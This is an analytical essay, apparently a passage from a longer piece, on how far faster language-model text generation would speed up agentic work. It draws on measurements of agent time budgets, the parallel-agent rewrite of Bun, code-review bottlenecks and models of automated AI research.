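The formula gives Cerebras's factor of 5.6 if the model spent 88 per cent of its time generating text and ran 14 times as fast throughout.

Each further tenfold speed-up in text generation saves less time than the one before. In the 100-minute task, the first leaves 9 minutes of thinking and 10 of everything else, so the task goes 5.3 times as fast. A second, for a hundredfold speed-up in total, makes the task only 1.7 times as fast as it was after the first.

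### How agents spend their time

Measurements of *p* for AI agents range from about 10 to 98 per cent. The highest values come from agents that mostly look things up or click through menus. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) reports that planning and reflection took 76 to 96 per cent of the time for one agent that operated a computer through its screen. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) puts the model's share at 71 to 98 per cent across its benchmarks. In *SPORK* (2026), agents waited for tools for 16 per cent of the time when they queried business databases, and for 37 per cent when they searched and read web pages. (The researchers simulated the databases and set a minimum delay of two seconds, so the 16 per cent is partly their own choice.)

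Programming agents spend more of their time on things other than generating text. *AgentCgroup* (2026) attributes only 40 to 45 per cent of the time to the model's reasoning. Starting the agent and its isolated working environment took 31 to 48 per cent, and tools, mainly used to run tests, took the rest. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) gave agents a fixed time limit and found that tools, mainly the agents' own code, took 54 to 73 per cent of the time with every model. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured ten applications in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*. One of them, an automated research agent, spent 90 per cent of its time running experiments.

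| Work | Model's share of the time | Task speed-up if the model runs 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Various benchmarks (*Agentic AI Workload Characteristics*) | 71–98% | 3.4 to 34 times |
| Operating a computer (*OSWorld-Human*) | 76–96% | 4 to 20 times |
| Databases and web search (*SPORK*) | 63–84% | 2.7 to 6 times |
| Programming, with start-up (*AgentCgroup*) | 40–45% | 1.7 to 1.8 times |
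| Writing and running code (*Agents Are Systems, Not Models*) | 27–46% | 1.4 to 1.8 times |
| Machine-learning research (Chang and colleagues) | At most 10% | 1.1 times |

None of these tasks would become a hundred times as fast, and most would become less than ten times as fast. The true gains would be a little smaller, because the model's share of the time includes reading prompts and tool results, which faster text generation doesn't shorten.

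Part of the spread comes from differences in equipment. Chang and colleagues point out that the same application can look limited by the model if the model is slow, or by the tools if the machine that runs them is slow. One of the models in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* generated 127 tokens per second and accounted for 30 per cent of the time. At 50 tokens per second, a typical flagship speed, its share would have been about half.

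A few long calls make up most of the tool time. In the coding sessions that *TraceLab* (2026) examines, a tool call took 16.8 seconds on average. With Claude, 70 per cent of the calls took less than a second, and together made up less than 1 per cent of the tool time. The 4.9 per cent that took more than a minute made up 92 per cent of it.

People cause even longer delays. Chang and colleagues found in records of real use that sessions often sat idle for minutes to hours between steps, in many cases presumably because the user was doing something else. The table leaves out this idle time.

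### Proofs, cell cultures and share prices

Mathematics should gain more than any other kind of work in the table, because proving a theorem takes little besides thought. If checking the proof by computer took 1 per cent of the total time, a model that thought a hundred times as fast would finish the work about fifty times faster.

A proof is also hard to divide among copies, since most steps depend on earlier ones. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, argues that this is true of all reasoning, because a mind has to build its inferences in sequence and can skip steps only by reusing knowledge that somebody has already worked out. If so, reaching a discovery from a given starting point takes some minimum number of steps. Extra copies can't reduce that number, but higher serial speed shortens every step.

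Some problems take so many steps that a faster computer hardly helps, and a better method helps far more. The essay gives the example of finding the shortest route through a couple of hundred cities by trying every possible order, which would outlast the universe even on computers millions of times more powerful than today's best. Adding one city multiplies the number of orders by about 200, so a hundredfold speed-up wouldn't make up for even one more city.

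Laboratory work is at the other extreme. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* notes that much research needs equipment and laboratories as well as researchers. If a biologist spends a tenth of a project thinking and the rest waiting for cells to grow, a hundredfold speed-up in thought makes the project 1.1 times as fast. Better thinking could still help by making some experiments unnecessary, but faster thinking would contribute to this only if the biologist had been short of time to think.

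In a contest, speed matters relative to the opponent's, and Gwern argues in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* that a small lead can be decisive. A trading firm whose computers react a nanosecond sooner may win most of the trades and push its rival into a loss. A robot hand with a high-speed camera can win every round of rock-paper-scissors, because it sees which shape the human hand is forming and picks the one that beats it. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game *StarCraft*, could beat people by controlling its units with superhuman speed, so researchers limited how fast it could act. Gwern regards speed, precise control and intelligence as partial substitutes for one another, so a rather stupid system can win if it is quick enough.

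His examples are all contests of reflexes, though, and language models are far too slow for those. At a hundred times human speed, a model needs 1.2 milliseconds per token, which is over a million times as long as the trader's nanosecond. Speed of thought would matter more in contests that last hours or days, such as a race between an attacker who looks for a flaw in a program and a defender who tries to fix it first. Neither side would have a lead in such a race if both could buy the same chips. If one side did have a lead, being twice as fast might be enough to win, and being a hundred times as fast would then add little.

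### Sixty-four copies at ordinary speed

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner and a group of AI agents translated Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. It took 11 days. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. By that estimate the project went 33 times as fast in calendar time. (Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model.)

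The speed came from using many copies of Claude in parallel. Sumner ran about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 copies working at once. In each loop, one copy wrote or fixed code, two others looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections. The job suited this arrangement unusually well because it consisted of 1,448 files to translate, with a large existing test suite to check the result.

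The copies wrote 690 million tokens, or about 726 per second over the 11 days. If all 64 had run the whole time, each would have averaged 11 tokens per second, about a fifth or a sixth of the normal speed of Anthropic's flagship. They presumably did not, but Sumner also describes much waiting. A single slow search command could freeze the disk for minutes, and the machine ran out of disk space and crashed several times. Sumner had to forbid the copies to run the compiler while they worked, so that they would not interfere with each other.

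In Bun's 11-day Rust rewrite, writing the code took about two days and fixing the compiler errors took about 12 hours, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. Much of the remaining time went to running the tests on six kinds of computer and fixing the failures. Even an infinitely fast model would have saved less than a quarter of the 11 days by speeding up the first two stages. How much time it would have saved after that depends on how long the tests ran, which Sumner doesn't report.

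A single copy running at 750 tokens per second, the advertised maximum for GPT-5.6 Sol, could have written as much text as Sumner's copies did in the same 11 days. But when one of Sumner's copies was waiting for a test, the others kept working. A single fast copy doing the jobs one at a time would have been idle during every wait. Ordinary copies can therefore finish divisible work with many delays sooner than a fast copy that writes the same number of tokens.

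### Twice the code, slower reviews

The port of Bun did not have to wait for other people's attention, but at most companies colleagues check each other's code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technical chief told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. The chief measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before the company adopts them.

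By April 2026, the average developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests per month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. He and colleagues attribute a gain of about 1.5 times to AI after allowing for changes that affected everyone at the company. The typical pull request nearly doubled in length, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

The gain was in quantity, and each piece of work took longer to get through. Total volume rose 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice the load. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer from the first human review to the final decision than others of similar size by the same author. The company coped by handing reviews to AI. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment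 fell from 39 to 21. He et al. found no rise in the share of changes that developers later had to undo, but they couldn't measure subtler damage to the code.

Suppose a change takes one day to write and one day to review. If AI reduces the writing time to zero, the change should go through twice as fast. If the review also becomes 20 per cent slower, the gain is only 1.7 times. A company can escape this limit by dropping the human review, and some programmers have largely done so. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code for AI research. Among contributors it calls fleet operators, who presumably direct many agents at once, the share of pull requests reviewed by another person fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent. In projects that stayed active throughout, the share fell only to about 40 per cent.

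### Fast researchers or many researchers?

Forecasters would care most about a speed-up in AI research, because faster research could produce still faster and better AI. Greenblatt and Lifland explore this question in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* by imagining three companies, each with a total of 10 million H100-years of computing power for research.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
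|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Nobody above today's median | As at a leading AI company | All world-class |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers that each work 50 times as fast as a person. Ryan Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. He argues that anyone who agrees SlowCorp would be badly handicapped should expect AutomatedCorp to have a comparable advantage over NormalCorp. His best guess is that AutomatedCorp would improve AI algorithms about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp.

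The factor of 50 includes a factor of three for working around the clock and some gain from better coordination, so the AI researchers think at most about 17 times as fast as people.

The post's numbers can also be used to compare speed with copies. Greenblatt assumes that at this scale, the value of a research staff grows with the 0.3 power of its size, so 50 times as many people do only 3.2 times as much. The computing power that runs 200,000 researchers at 50 times human speed could run 10 million at human speed, or more, since slow copies use computing power more efficiently. Ten million is 2,500 times NormalCorp's staff, but under the same assumption they would do only about 10 times as much research. The 200,000 fast researchers would do 50 × 3.2 = 160 times as much as NormalCorp's staff, if each could use all of the extra time.

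Greenblatt's guess of 20 is far below 160, even though he also assumes better researchers. This is presumably because computing power is held fixed, so a researcher who thinks faster still can't run more experiments.

Greenblatt considers several reasons why speeding up work from slow to normal might matter more than speeding it up from normal to fast. People lose time whenever they start something new, which especially hurts a company with only one week. A few excellent researchers may matter a great deal, while thousands more add little. A farmer with a hundredth of the usual water loses most of the wheat, but a hundred times the usual water barely helps. He doubts that this last point applies to AI research, where computing power has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since 2012 without any sign that researchers had too much or too little.

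One reader raised an objection that Greenblatt's list doesn't fully address. Research methods have evolved to suit today's mix of people and computers, so a company suddenly forced to work like SlowCorp would do badly partly because its methods no longer fit. Automation doesn't reverse that loss. If the misfit explains much of SlowCorp's weakness, the comparison overstates AutomatedCorp's advantage.

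### Can faster research sustain itself?

Greenblatt's figure applies to a single moment. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a study for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what would happen afterwards if AI did all the research and the number of chips stayed the same. Better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who improve the software further. But the easy improvements come first, so each one takes more effort than the last.

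Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months, which is Eth and Davidson's estimate of the recent pace, and lets the company run twice as many AI researchers. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the second takes 4.5 months and the third takes 3.4. If each needs three times as much, the second takes nine months and progress slows. Eth and Davidson compare past software progress with the growth in the number of human researchers and conclude that progress would probably accelerate. They measure effort by the number of researchers, so their conclusion is mainly about the effect of having more researchers.

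Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, examine the same loop with people still doing part of the work. They multiply three quantities: how much research productivity rises when AI gets better, how much algorithms improve with more research, and how much AI improves with better algorithms. If the product exceeds one, progress accelerates without more people or chips. They estimate that this requires each point on Epoch's index of AI capability to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. The actual figure has been around 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, though it seems to be rising.

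The two results are compatible, since Eth and Davidson assume that AI has entirely replaced the researchers. Cunningham and colleagues also show how the loop could stall before that happens. If training a model involves two kinds of computation and AI improves only one, the other soon accounts for nearly all of the total. This is Amdahl's law applied to algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate covers overall productivity and does not separate the effects of faster AI, better AI and more AI.

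Serial speed has a more direct role in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which adds a delay between an improvement in AI and its effect on further research. During this delay, developers have to test ideas, train a new model, evaluate it and deploy it. If thinking takes up one month of a six-month cycle, making it a hundred times faster shortens the cycle to about five months.

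### Can engineers remove the waiting?

All these shares describe work that people organised around today's speeds. If models became a hundred times as fast, waiting would take more time than anything else, and engineers would have good reason to get rid of it.

Some of the delay outside text generation should be easy to remove. One of the models in *AgentCgroup* spent about 45 per cent of the time reasoning, 31 per cent starting up and 24 per cent using tools. Making the model a hundred times faster would make its tasks 1.8 times as fast, or about four times as fast if the operator also kept working environments ready. Chang and colleagues cut response times by 29 to 40 per cent by scheduling different kinds of request separately. They also found that repeated queries made up 67 per cent of the searches in one service, so saved answers could replace many of them. Gwern suggests that a model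 waiting for a user's reply could prepare its response to each likely answer.

Fast models would even help with this, because they would have time to do work that may turn out to be useless. But saved answers and early starts don't help with a test of new code, which has to wait until the code exists. Engineers can split a long test suite across many computers, as Sumner did, but the suite will still take at least as long as its longest test.

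Machine-learning experiments are harder to shorten because they need the same scarce chips as the models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments and only 10 per cent to the final training of its models. A company that runs its AI researchers faster without buying more chips has less computing left for the experiments they propose.

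Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also let experiments and training runs use less compute, so these could speed up too. Greenblatt imagines that AutomatedCorp could train a model roughly as good as GPT-4 in a week on 100 H100s. For researchers who work 50 times as fast as people, that week would still feel like a year. They could spend it running other experiments or analyzing earlier ones, which would help as long as small experiments taught them most of what they needed to know.

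A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* (2025) doubted that faster researchers would speed up progress. The commenter argued that progress depends on the number of experiments close to the largest size possible at the time, and that this number has not grown with total computing power because the largest size grew too. The transformer is evidence for this view. By Josephson's estimate, it saved much computing only in large models, so fast researchers who tested it on small ones might have passed it over.
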